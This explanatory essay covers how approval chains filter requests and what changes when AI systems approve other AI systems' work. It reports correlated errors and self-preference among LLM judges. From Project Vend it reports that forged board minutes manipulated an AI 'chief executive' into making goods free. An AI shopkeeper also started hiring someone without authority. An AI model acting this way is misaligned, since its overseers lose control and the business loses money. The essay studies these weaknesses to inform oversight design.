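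If the division head knows the candidates, he picks the one that is best for the company. If only the department head knows them, she proposes her favourite, and he must decide without knowing whether it is also best for the company. Signing is worth $70,000 on average and refusing is worth nothing, while picking another candidate blindly would probably lose money. He therefore signs, although he knows three in ten such proposals are wrong for the company. He chooses from his own knowledge 25% of the time and relies on hers 60% of the time. In the other 15%, neither knows enough to start anything.

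In this example, the senior approver should reject proposals he does not understand if a wrong one would lose the company more than about $233,000. Aghion and Tirole also point out that an uninformed approver can sometimes refuse to sign until the subordinate proves that the project is not harmful, but this works only if the subordinate has evidence the approver can verify.

Checking is worth $44,000 to the company in this example, because an informed division head gets it the full $100,000 instead of an average of $56,000. If he and the department head agreed 90% of the time, checking would be worth only $28,000. It makes sense for him to check less closely the more he trusts her.

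More checking can also discourage the department head. Her effort to understand the candidates benefits her only when the division head does not overrule her. If his chance of being informed rose from 25% to 75%, her reward would fall by two-thirds, and she would probably bring him fewer ideas. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company can gain by giving managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. A heavy workload limits interference more reliably than a promise not to interfere, which managers would be tempted to break.

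This argument applies to finding good projects, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with embezzlement and tax evasion, where everyone knows what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Deliberately asking for more processors than a job needs is more like tax evasion, so a busy division head may encourage both new ideas and padded requests.

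Urgency, like overload, leads a superior to check requests less. In one model, a superior who loses money by delaying a product investigates it less when it will soon be obsolete, and may sign without checking at all. A subordinate might therefore hold back a doubtful proposal until there is little time to examine it. But a suspicious superior could treat lateness as a warning, since a subordinate whose project suits them both has no reason to wait.

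### Passing up the conclusion without the evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The recipient can seldom tell whether the conclusion was right, and has to rely mainly on her confidence in whoever drew it. This gives the person who saw the evidence a good deal of influence.

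Suppose a team estimates from trial runs that a job will cost between $180,000 and $330,000, most likely $250,000. The team adds 20% to be safe and asks for $300,000. The department head remembers a project that ran out of money and adds another 20%, and the division head adds 10%. The chief executive receives a request for $396,000. Nobody has lied to her, and each margin might have been reasonable on its own, but she doesn't see the trial runs or the three margins. If she routinely cuts every request by a quarter, people will soon learn to ask for a third more.

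In a chain of approvals, every figure can reach the next level exactly as its author wrote it without the chief executive learning how uncertain the original estimate was. Bartlett's retold stories, by contrast, changed because people misremembered them.

She could ask for the trial results, but she could not do so for every request. If each of the 240 requests in the earlier example came with 20 pages of evidence, somebody would have to read 4,800 pages a year and understand research in 20 units. Large organisations therefore need uncertainty absorption, although they can choose which requests are important enough to send up with the evidence attached.

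Subordinates may also prefer to withhold evidence. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who already has information that would make it easier for her superior to investigate. Sharing it raises the chance that he finds a project he likes better and overrules her. If she has an 80% chance of understanding the candidate projects herself, she gains from sharing only if his preferred project would, on average, give her more than 80% of the benefit of her own favourite. A better-informed subordinate may therefore have less reason to share. Aghion and Tirole find that when the two have very different aims, she shares more if she has the formal right to decide, because she no longer risks being overruled.

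### Which investments reach headquarters?

For *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), Joseph Bower followed four investment projects through a large diversified company. The projects began with specialists who saw a need, such as a shortage of factory capacity, and worked out what to build. A middle manager then decided whether to sponsor the project. Sponsors staked their reputation for good judgement on the projects they backed, so they had to consider how a failure would affect their careers. Top managers influenced these choices mainly by how they organised the company and measured and rewarded its managers. By the time they saw a formal proposal, people below them had made most of the important choices.

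A sponsor who worries about her record will probably stop many weak projects, but she may also stop some good ones. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of bringing in $10 million. The company gains $1 million on average, but four out of five sponsors of such projects will have a failure to explain. If they all decline to sponsor them, the company loses good projects that headquarters never had the chance to approve.

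Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015), in *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, surveyed more than 1,000 American chief executives in 2006. About 38% said they allocated capital among divisions with little or no help, and only 4% left the decision almost entirely to others. Across five kinds of financial decision, chief executives of large firms and of firms with many divisions delegated more, which fits the idea that overload shifts real authority downwards. Those who had been in the job longer delegated less, but tenure made much less difference to investment and capital allocation decisions, for which chief executives depend heavily on what people in the divisions know.

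The chief executives also rated what mattered when they divided capital among divisions. A project's net present value, which is today's value of the money it should bring in minus its cost, was important to 79%. The manager's reputation for delivering on earlier projects mattered to 71%, the manager's confidence in the project to 69%, and senior management's "gut feel" to 48%. Reputation and confidence are facts about the manager, and the forecasts behind a net present value usually come from the division that wants the money, so chief executives seem to rely heavily on their trust in the source, as March and Simon would have expected. Graham and colleagues note that Bower also found headquarters readier to accept ideas from managers with a record of delivering.

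These results may not apply equally to the largest companies. Most of the firms were private, and the median firm had sales of only $62 million, so many of the chief executives probably knew their managers well. The chief executives may also have been unaware of some influences on their own decisions. Only 10% said that corporate politics affected capital allocation, compared with 23% of the American finance chiefs in a parallel survey, most of whom worked at other firms.

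### Does a high approval rate mean that nobody is checking?

For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) surveyed the finance chiefs of 115 diversified companies in Western Europe in 2010. In the median firm, divisions sent headquarters 20 investment proposals a year. Headquarters approved 78% of proposals on average, but the rate ranged from 17% in one firm to 100% in others. The finance chiefs also said that headquarters closely scrutinised 69% of proposals on average.

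About 71% of respondents agreed that division managers knew more about their businesses than headquarters did. Some 56% said these managers tried to influence how headquarters allocated capital, and just over half reported that the divisions' financial forecasts were higher than the eventual results. Only 11% thought the managers would work harder if they ran independent companies.

The approval rate could still be a good sign. Hoang and colleagues suggest that division managers might submit only their most promising projects to protect their reputations. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can be a misleading measure of real authority, because subordinates do not propose what they expect a superior to reject.

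Two very different headquarters could both approve 78% of proposals. One understands every proposal it receives and approves the 78 in every 100 that are good. The other receives only 50 good proposals in every 100 and understands 44% of what it receives. It rejects 22 of the 50 bad proposals and approves the other 28 along with the good ones, so more than a third of the proposals it approves are bad.

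The scrutiny figure does not settle the matter either, because the averages are compatible with at least two patterns. Headquarters may have approved everything it did not examine closely, in which case it must have refused about a third of what it did examine closely. Or it may have rejected the obviously weak proposals at a glance and approved everything it examined closely.

Disappointing results also do not prove that managers exaggerated. Even if every forecast is honest, some will be too high and others too low by chance. Projects whose forecasts are too high look more attractive, so managers propose them more often, and those projects then disappoint on average. Deliberate exaggeration would add to this effect, and the finance chiefs' answers do not separate the two.

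To find out which explanation is right, a company would need records of the proposals its divisions rejected as well as those they sent up. If the divisions filter well, independent experts with access to all the evidence should rate the rejected proposals much lower. The same experts could examine a random sample of approved proposals and count how many headquarters should have refused. The company could also look at periods when headquarters was unusually busy. If headquarters normally catches bad proposals by reading them, approvals should rise when it is busy and the approved projects should turn out worse. If the divisions do most of the filtering, or if headquarters never reads closely, a busy period should make little difference, and only the experts' sample would distinguish those two cases.

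### When the supervisor sides with the team

So far, the division head has been ignorant but honest with his superiors. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Tirole asked what happens when someone in the middle learns the truth and would rather not report it. His model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent knows whether the work is easy or hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how hard it is, and can hide that proof but not forge it. The principal sees only the result of the work and whatever the supervisor reports.

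If the work is hard, the agent wants the principal to know, because the principal will then expect less, and the supervisor has no reason to stay silent. If the work is easy, the agent benefits from the principal's ignorance and may offer the supervisor something to hide the proof. The supervisor then becomes the agent's advocate and reports only what helps the agent. A team can reward a division head without money, by being loyal, helping with his favourite project, or not complaining about him.

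The principal can prevent the supervisor from hiding proof by rewarding him at least as much for reporting it as the agent would give him for hiding it. Suppose 100 teams at the invented company each ask for $400,000 of computing time. Half need all of it, and the others need only $250,000. The division head finds proof of what a team needs in 60% of cases. The chief executive grants whatever the proof supports, or the full $400,000 if there is none.

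A team that has padded its request values the extra $150,000 of computing at $60,000, so it could offer the division head favours worth up to that much. To outbid these teams, the chief executive has to pay him $60,000 for each of the 30 padded requests he can expose, or $1.8 million in total. This is worth paying because it saves the company $4.5 million of computing, but an honest division head would have saved the same amount for his ordinary salary.

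The chief executive can reduce these rewards by granting less when there is no proof. Suppose she grants only $340,000 in those cases. A successful padded request now brings in $90,000 of extra computing, which the team values at $36,000, and the total cost of the rewards falls by $720,000. The company also spends $2.4 million less on the 40 teams without proof. But 20 of those teams needed the full amount, so the cut saves money overall only if the lost work costs the company less than $156,000 for each of them. Without the risk of collusion, no rewards would be needed, and that limit would be $120,000. The risk that the division head will collude with dishonest teams therefore gives the chief executive a reason to underfund honest ones.

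If she sets the rewards correctly, nobody makes such a deal, so an outsider looking for corrupt bargains would find none even though the company is paying to prevent them. The rewards may also need to be higher than in this example, because the division head's income would depend on his luck in finding proof, and most people want compensation for that risk.

The scheme is harder to apply to research requests because proof of padding is rare. In Tirole's model the supervisor cannot invent evidence, but a division head who earned $60,000 for every padded request he reported might start to see padding where there was none. The chief executive would have to check his reports, but she hired him because she could not easily judge the requests herself.

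### Allies of the wrong person

A simpler defence is to appoint someone who wants what the principal wants. The "ally principle" in political science is the prediction that principals delegate more to agents who share their preferences. The survey by Hoang and colleagues offers some support. Where finance chiefs reported serious conflicts between headquarters and the divisions, about 32% of capital spending needed no approval from headquarters, compared with 44% elsewhere. But the same people reported both the conflicts and the spending, and the researchers did not observe what happened when a firm's conflicts grew or faded.

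The principle also has exceptions in theory. Aghion and Tirole find that it holds when a principal delegates to make a job more attractive to the agent. But when she delegates to encourage initiative, the effect of shared preferences is less clear. A superior who usually agrees with a subordinate will approve most of the subordinate's proposals anyway, so delegating the formal right to decide may change little.

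In a chain, a principal also has to know whether the intermediary shares the aims of the people below him. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals from a department are good for the department but wrong for the company. A division head who shares the chief executive's aims but understands only half of the proposals will stop 15 of those 30. One who shares the department's aims will stop none of them, even if he understands every proposal, so his signature adds no check.

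His signature can even do harm if the chief executive wrongly believes that he shares her aims, because she may then stop checking these proposals herself. He can give sensible reasons for all his recommendations, so she is unlikely to discover her mistake unless she sometimes arranges an audit that bypasses him.

An approver can share a requester's preferences without any secret bargain between them. A division head who used to run the department may sincerely believe that its work deserves more money, and an AI approver might prefer proposals written by other AI systems. Tirole's rewards for disclosing proof would do little here, because a supervisor who thinks a project is good has no proof to hide.

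Agency loss can build up along a chain even when every manager appoints an ally. If each appointee is slightly keener to spend than the manager who chose them, the small differences add up, as they do when each level slightly relaxes the board's standard.

A principal may want an intermediary who partly sides with the people below. Aghion and Tirole suggest that owners can reassure employees that they will not lose every argument by leaving hard decisions, such as layoffs, to managers whose aims fall between the owners' and the employees'. This makes people more willing to join the organisation and propose ideas. A division head with some sympathy for his researchers might therefore bring the company projects that a stricter head would never hear about. But his sympathy helps the company only if he still refuses some of their requests.

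## What changes when the approvers are AI systems with similar training?

Suppose the invented company replaces its department heads, division heads and finance director with AI managers, which are AI systems with the power to approve, refuse or send back the requests or work of other AI systems. The signing-authority matrix stays the same. The people who held these posts had studied different subjects and worked in different places, but their replacements are probably all large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and then from feedback on their answers. Rival developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

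AI approvers with similar training may make the same mistakes, favor the same kind of writing and have the same reasons to approve. They may also be the first approvers to read everything they approve. Most of the evidence comes from models that answered exam questions or compared pieces of text, so applying it to a chain of approvals requires some inference.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared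 with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The same researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, which is closer to what an approver does. They compared some of the ratings with human ones and found that the models tended to overrate or underrate the same candidates, with a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a good candidate too low, every model that rates the candidate correctly will seem too generous.

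In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The overlap was larger among the more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of the difference.

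Neither result shows how often two AI managers would approve the same bad request. An approver has only two options, so two approvers who are both wrong about a request always give the same answer. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time, which is what matters in a chain. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions, and if their mistakes overlap heavily, both might be wrong on 20%. The 60% figure could apply in both cases, but as approvers the second pair would both be wrong more than twice as often.

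When models choose between two options, Goel and colleagues' measure reduces to an older one called error consistency. It is 0 when two models are both right or both wrong only as often as independent models would be, and 1 when they always are. It would be 0 for the first pair above and about 0.52 for the second. But it counts wrongful refusals together with wrongful approvals, so a company worried about wrongful approvals would have to calculate it for bad requests alone.

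Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were right or wrong. All nine gave better marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

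The likely reason is that a judge cannot see a mistake it would have made itself. If the team's AI system miscalculates and asks for 400 processors when the job needs 250, an AI manager with similar training may repeat the miscalculation and conclude that the request is correct. The error is then present before the first approval, and adding approvers of the same kind does little to catch it.

### Nine models, two votes

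*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how often models are wrong together. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their majority view counted as correct. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

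If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For Kohli's panel, *ρ* was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. On a task with only two options, choosing the better of two answers, they were worth 2.0. Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, though this comparison favours the people, since their own majority defined the right answer.

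Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The small models in the table are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
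| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models shared few errors with small models.

These figures suggest that a company that wants two signatures would catch slightly more bad requests by pairing a leading model with a small one instead of another leading model, but would refuse many more good requests. Suppose AI managers made errors at these rates on good and bad requests alike. A leading model would pass 8% of bad requests, and two of them would both pass about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. If a small model gave the second signature, about 3.6% would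 get past both, because the small model's errors, though far more common, fall mostly on other requests. But that pair would refuse 38% of good requests, compared with 11% for the two leading models.

Nobody has established why the leading models make similar errors. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training with a common form of reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence that this kind of training alone does not cause the similarity. Other possible causes are shared training text, training on a larger scale, or that strong models now fail on only a few difficult cases.

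An AI approver's record can also look better than it is. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) used GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to check a language test made of sentence pairs, each with one sentence labelled acceptable. When choosing between the two English sentences, the models agreed with the majority of human judges more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught 9–20% of the labels that people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Because most labels are right, a checker that almost always accepts the label will agree with the majority most of the time.

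The English test had only 19 rejected labels, so those percentages are rough. In Quebec French, with 112 rejected labels, the models did nearly as well as one person. Tang and Qu also found that where Gemini objected to a label that people accepted, ten other models were much more likely to get the sentence pair wrong. Similarly, an AI manager might mistakenly refuse requests that other AI managers would also misjudge, so appealing to a second one would often fail.

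### Would a model-written request get an easier hearing?

An approver can understand a request perfectly and still be swayed too much by how it is written. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, presented as if they were different items. A person had written one description and a model had written the other.

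To test whether the model-written text was better, the researchers had 13 human assistants make the same choices without knowing who had written what. They counted as bias only how much more often models preferred model-written text than the assistants did. Models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, while the assistants chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%), and there was no gap for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5.

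The experiment therefore controlled for item quality, and for writing quality as far as six assistants per category could judge it. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the models were responding to AI authorship itself. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accepted that the models might instead treat a familiar style as a sign that the product was good. They called this a halo effect and pointed out that it would put people at the same disadvantage. They also agreed that the comparison needs a larger and more varied group of people.

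Models might favour their own text or model-written text in general, and the difference matters when choosing a second approver. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data from Laurito's experiment and found that models chose text from their own model only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general habits predicted, a gap small enough to be chance. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this competing interest, but the underlying counts are public. If the result holds for newer models, appointing a different model as the second approver would not remove the advantage of a model-written request.

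Research on LLM judges that score answers finds more self-preference, but it is hard to separate from quality, because a good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, accounted for how well each judge could evaluate the questions. Almost all the apparent self-preference then disappeared on mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed it on a general-knowledge test. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no significant self-preference after controlling for answer quality and each judge's severity.

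By contrast, the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of other models ranked it. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect.

Models from the same family may also favour each other. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges never scored their own answers, yet according to Žatuchin they still favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A company that used one developer's models to both write and approve requests would run this risk.

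The models in Laurito and colleagues' study also had to choose one of two options, while an approver can usually approve both. If two teams compete for the last processors in a budget, the team that writes its own request may lose to the one that uses a model. Nobody has shown that an AI manager with enough money for both would approve more requests because models wrote them. If every team used a model, no team would have this advantage over another, but the approver might still judge all the requests too favorably.

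### Reasons to say yes

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students and labelled each piece of feedback valid or invalid. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). A majority vote of all 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The experiment is among the closest to an approval decision because the models were free to accept all of the feedback or none of it.

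Jain and colleagues call the pattern agreeableness, but they measured what the models accepted, not why. The results would look the same whether a model was biased toward agreeing or unable to find the fault. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) does report that early models tended to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, so a model might describe itself as both outgoing and shy. People on average showed no such tendency.

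Newer models are not all lenient. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a comparison of ratings in global health, reports that the odds of GPT-5 rating a response higher than human raters did were about one to three, while the odds for Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost six to one. A chain that used both might have one approver that refused too much and another that refused too little, which is a different problem from a shared tendency to approve.

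The argument that common training will make AI managers lenient is an inference. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate a helpful "yes" above a well-founded "no". A model that learns to prefer "yes" may also help the wrong party. An AI manager's principal is the company, but the team writes to it, explains its difficulties and makes requests. If each level is slightly too lenient, the leniency adds up along the chain.

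The way a company scores its AI managers could have the same effect without any such habit. Suppose a team asks for $90,000 of computing time to produce work worth $60,000. An AI manager scored on the output of the units below it gains by approving, because its score includes the value of the work but not the cost of the computing. If the company scores the next three levels the same way, all four managers approve and the company loses $30,000. More intelligence would not help, because each manager has correctly worked out what raises its score. If the score deducted the computing cost, all four would refuse.

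Human managers can have the same incentive, as Downs's "advocates" do when they fight for their own department. But people also care about their reputations, their next jobs and what the finance director thinks of them, and these concerns vary between managers. With AI managers, a company could copy a single scoring rule to every level, but it could also correct that rule in an afternoon, while changing what human managers want might take years. There is little direct evidence of how AI managers behave under such rules, apart from small trials such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which one AI agent supervised another that ran a shop.

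### The case for AI approvers

Human approvers often scrutinize requests less because they lack time. An AI manager can read all 4,800 pages of evidence behind the 240 requests in the earlier example, so nobody has to send a conclusion up the chain without its evidence. The chief executive who received a request for $396,000 could have an AI approver go back to the trial runs, find the original estimate of $250,000 and notice that three people had each added a margin.

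When checks cost less, approvers are also less tempted to leave them to others. In the volunteer's dilemma, four approvers all stopped checking when a check cost each of them $500 and they shared a $20,000 loss. If a check costs $5 instead, each approver skips about 22% of requests, and all four skip the same bad request only about 0.2% of the time. The company can avoid the dilemma entirely by instructing every AI manager to read every file. The temptation could return if the company also scored its AI managers on speed or on how little computing they used.

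Tiredness should also matter less, because a company can give each request to a fresh copy of the model, so that the three-hundredth file gets the same treatment as the first. An AI manager has no friends at work to offend by refusing a request, and no obvious reason to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year, as some accounts officials in Punjab did. These advantages follow from how the systems work, but nobody has yet measured them in a real chain of approvals.

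It is less clear whether an AI manager would check a request less carefully if it learned that someone else had already approved it. People who inspected circuit boards that a reliable robot had already checked looked at them for as long as before but noticed less. Žatuchin reports that in experiments by Chae and colleagues, merely labeling an answer as an AI judge's own shifted the score the judge gave it. A note saying that the department head has already approved a request might shift an AI manager's verdict in the same way.

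A company could test whether an earlier signature affects an AI approver's decision by submitting the same request twice, once with the signature and once without. This is difficult with people, because they remember the request and may guess the purpose of the test. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* describes a similar check of whether AI judges' verdicts changed with the candidates' order or identity, the wording of the instructions or the random seed. *AI to publish knowledge*, an opinion article about scientific publishing, argues that people can measure and correct AI models' biases using test sets, while the influence of a human reviewer's biases is hard to assess systematically.

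The company could also test for shared errors by planting 200 bad requests, giving all of them to both approvers, and counting how many both miss. This test would not cover faults that nobody at the company has thought of.

AI managers can also read every request and still miss the bad ones. Suppose that in a human chain of four, only one person reads each request, and she catches 70% of the bad ones, so 30% get through. If four AI managers read every request, each catch 70%, and share a verdict on half of all requests but judge the rest independently, about 15% get through, half as many as in the human chain. But if each AI manager catches only 25%, like many of Jain's models, about 53% get through.

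Even a diligent approver cannot read what the team has left out of the request. An AI manager that knows only what the request contains is like the uninformed division head, and a team that can get by with $250,000 of computing has no reason to attach the calculation that proves it. If checking becomes easier, teams may also attach less or be discouraged from proposing ideas, as Aghion and Tirole would predict.

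### Different models, instructions and information

A company can choose how much its AI approvers differ, which it can seldom do with people, but some differences do little to make their errors more independent. When Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine models were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Choosing one model from each family did not help either. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different providers as among models from one provider, and that only mixing strong models with weak ones made the errors much more independent.

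But in these experiments every judge received the same text and answered the same question, which is the arrangement most likely to produce shared errors. A company could instead ask one AI manager whether the plan needs 400 processors and another whether the price is fair, as organisations already do with engineers and accountants. It could also show one manager the team's request and the other only the records of what the team's previous jobs used.

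If a request contains a convincing mistake, two similar models that read it may both accept it. A model that can also see that the last three jobs ran on half the processors requested has a reason to object, even if its training was identical. No one has yet measured how much such records would reduce shared errors among AI approvers. Using them would also take more work than rewording an instruction, because somebody has to collect them from a source that the team cannot edit.

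## What have AI managers done when placed over AI workers?

Software for running teams of AI agents often puts one agent in charge of the others. The manager agent hands out tasks, reads what the worker agents produce and can send it back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes this authority as the default in such software. The default reflects what developers expect people to want, but it doesn't show how many companies use it. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) says that coding agents such as Claude Code work like individual contributors, with a single model analysing the problem, writing the code and checking it. But some programmers already run many agents at once. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes Gas Town, a system that coordinates many coding agents and accepts some mess in exchange for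 speed.

These manager agents mostly judge work. An agent that had to approve another agent's financial decisions is more like a department head. The best-known example helped run a vending machine.

### A chief executive for a small shop

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes and other goods at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a newer model, better tools and a boss. The boss, an agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive, ran on the same underlying model. It set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and to keep every margin at 50% or more.

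After Seymour Cash, an AI manager, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but granted about eight for every one it refused.

Refusing one request in nine would not normally cut discounts by 80%. The chief executive may have refused mainly discount requests, or Claudius may have made fewer of them once it knew the minimum margin. Anthropic also found that better instructions curbed Claudius's discounts and that staff grew tired of asking for deals, so the chief executive was not responsible for the whole drop.

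Some of the leniency seems to have moved from discounts to refunds and credits, which cost the shop more each time. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $5 and 20 refunds of $25 in a month, at a total cost of $1,000. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give 20 discounts and 60 refunds, at a total cost of $1,600. A company that tracked only the number of discounts would still judge the new approver very successful. Anthropic's figures are counts, not dollar amounts, so the real total could have risen or fallen.

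The shop became more profitable, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. It gives more credit to a procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer's request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. It could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Requiring Claudius to look up this information seems to have worked better than requiring it to ask permission.

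Anthropic attributes the disappointing performance of the chief executive, Seymour Cash, to its sharing many of Claudius's blind spots, as expected of two agents that run on the same model. For example, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Many human managers would have missed that law too, so this case is weak evidence that the shared model was to blame.

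Anthropic also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This fits the shared-blind-spot explanation, because a second agent with the same training would be nice to the same customers. But other developers also train their models to be helpful, so a chief executive built on another company's model might have been just as generous. Project Vend did not test one, nor did it test a human chief executive.

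The eight-to-one ratio is also hard to interpret because nobody judged how many of the requests deserved approval. A customer who receives the wrong item should get a refund, and a careful manager might have granted most of these requests. Claudius was also asking on behalf of its customers, whereas a research team would ask for money or computing power for itself, although both have the same kind of reason to seek approval. The customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, some of whom were testing how much they could get away with. The agents' financial powers were also limited, since Claudius could not pay suppliers and had to go through a human for every purchase.

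Supervision itself used computing time. Claudius and Seymour Cash had a private channel for reports and strategy, but Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Stricter instructions eventually stopped this.

### Forged orders from the board

Anthropic later handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal to see how it coped with customers outside the company. In the Journal's account, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the agents at first rejected requests for lower prices. Then a reporter showed Claudius a document in which the business's purpose was partly to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the Journal's employees. She added forged minutes in which a board of directors suspended the chief executive's power to approve anything and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on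 to Seymour Cash, which discussed it with Claudius and accepted the supposed board's decision, making everything free again.

The reporter persuaded the chief executive, Seymour Cash, that it no longer had the authority to refuse requests, so she did not need to convince it that any particular request was a good one. Authority is supposed to pass down a chain, but here the approver believed a claim about authority that came up from a customer through the shopkeeper, Claudius. A stricter standard for discounts would not have prevented this, but a signing-authority matrix might have, if Seymour Cash had consulted a copy that customers and Claudius could not alter.

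Something similar had already happened at Anthropic. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. On another occasion, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was illegally low, it replied that the chief executive would have had to approve the hire anyway. Claudius evidently knew it needed approval, but it had started negotiating before getting it.

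### From vending machines to cafés

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) describes each business as having a lead agent, acting as a "mechanical CEO", and sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. This structure resembles a company's hierarchy much more than one agent managing another does. But the figures reported from these businesses cover sales and stock, so an outsider cannot learn from them how often a lead agent turns down a sub-agent's request.

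At a café in Stockholm with human workers, an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own description of Mona's first week of ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

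The baristas knew the kitchen had no stove, but Mona could buy the eggs without asking them. If an AI sub-agent had handled procurement and known no more about the kitchen than Mona did, the order might have passed through two levels without an objection.

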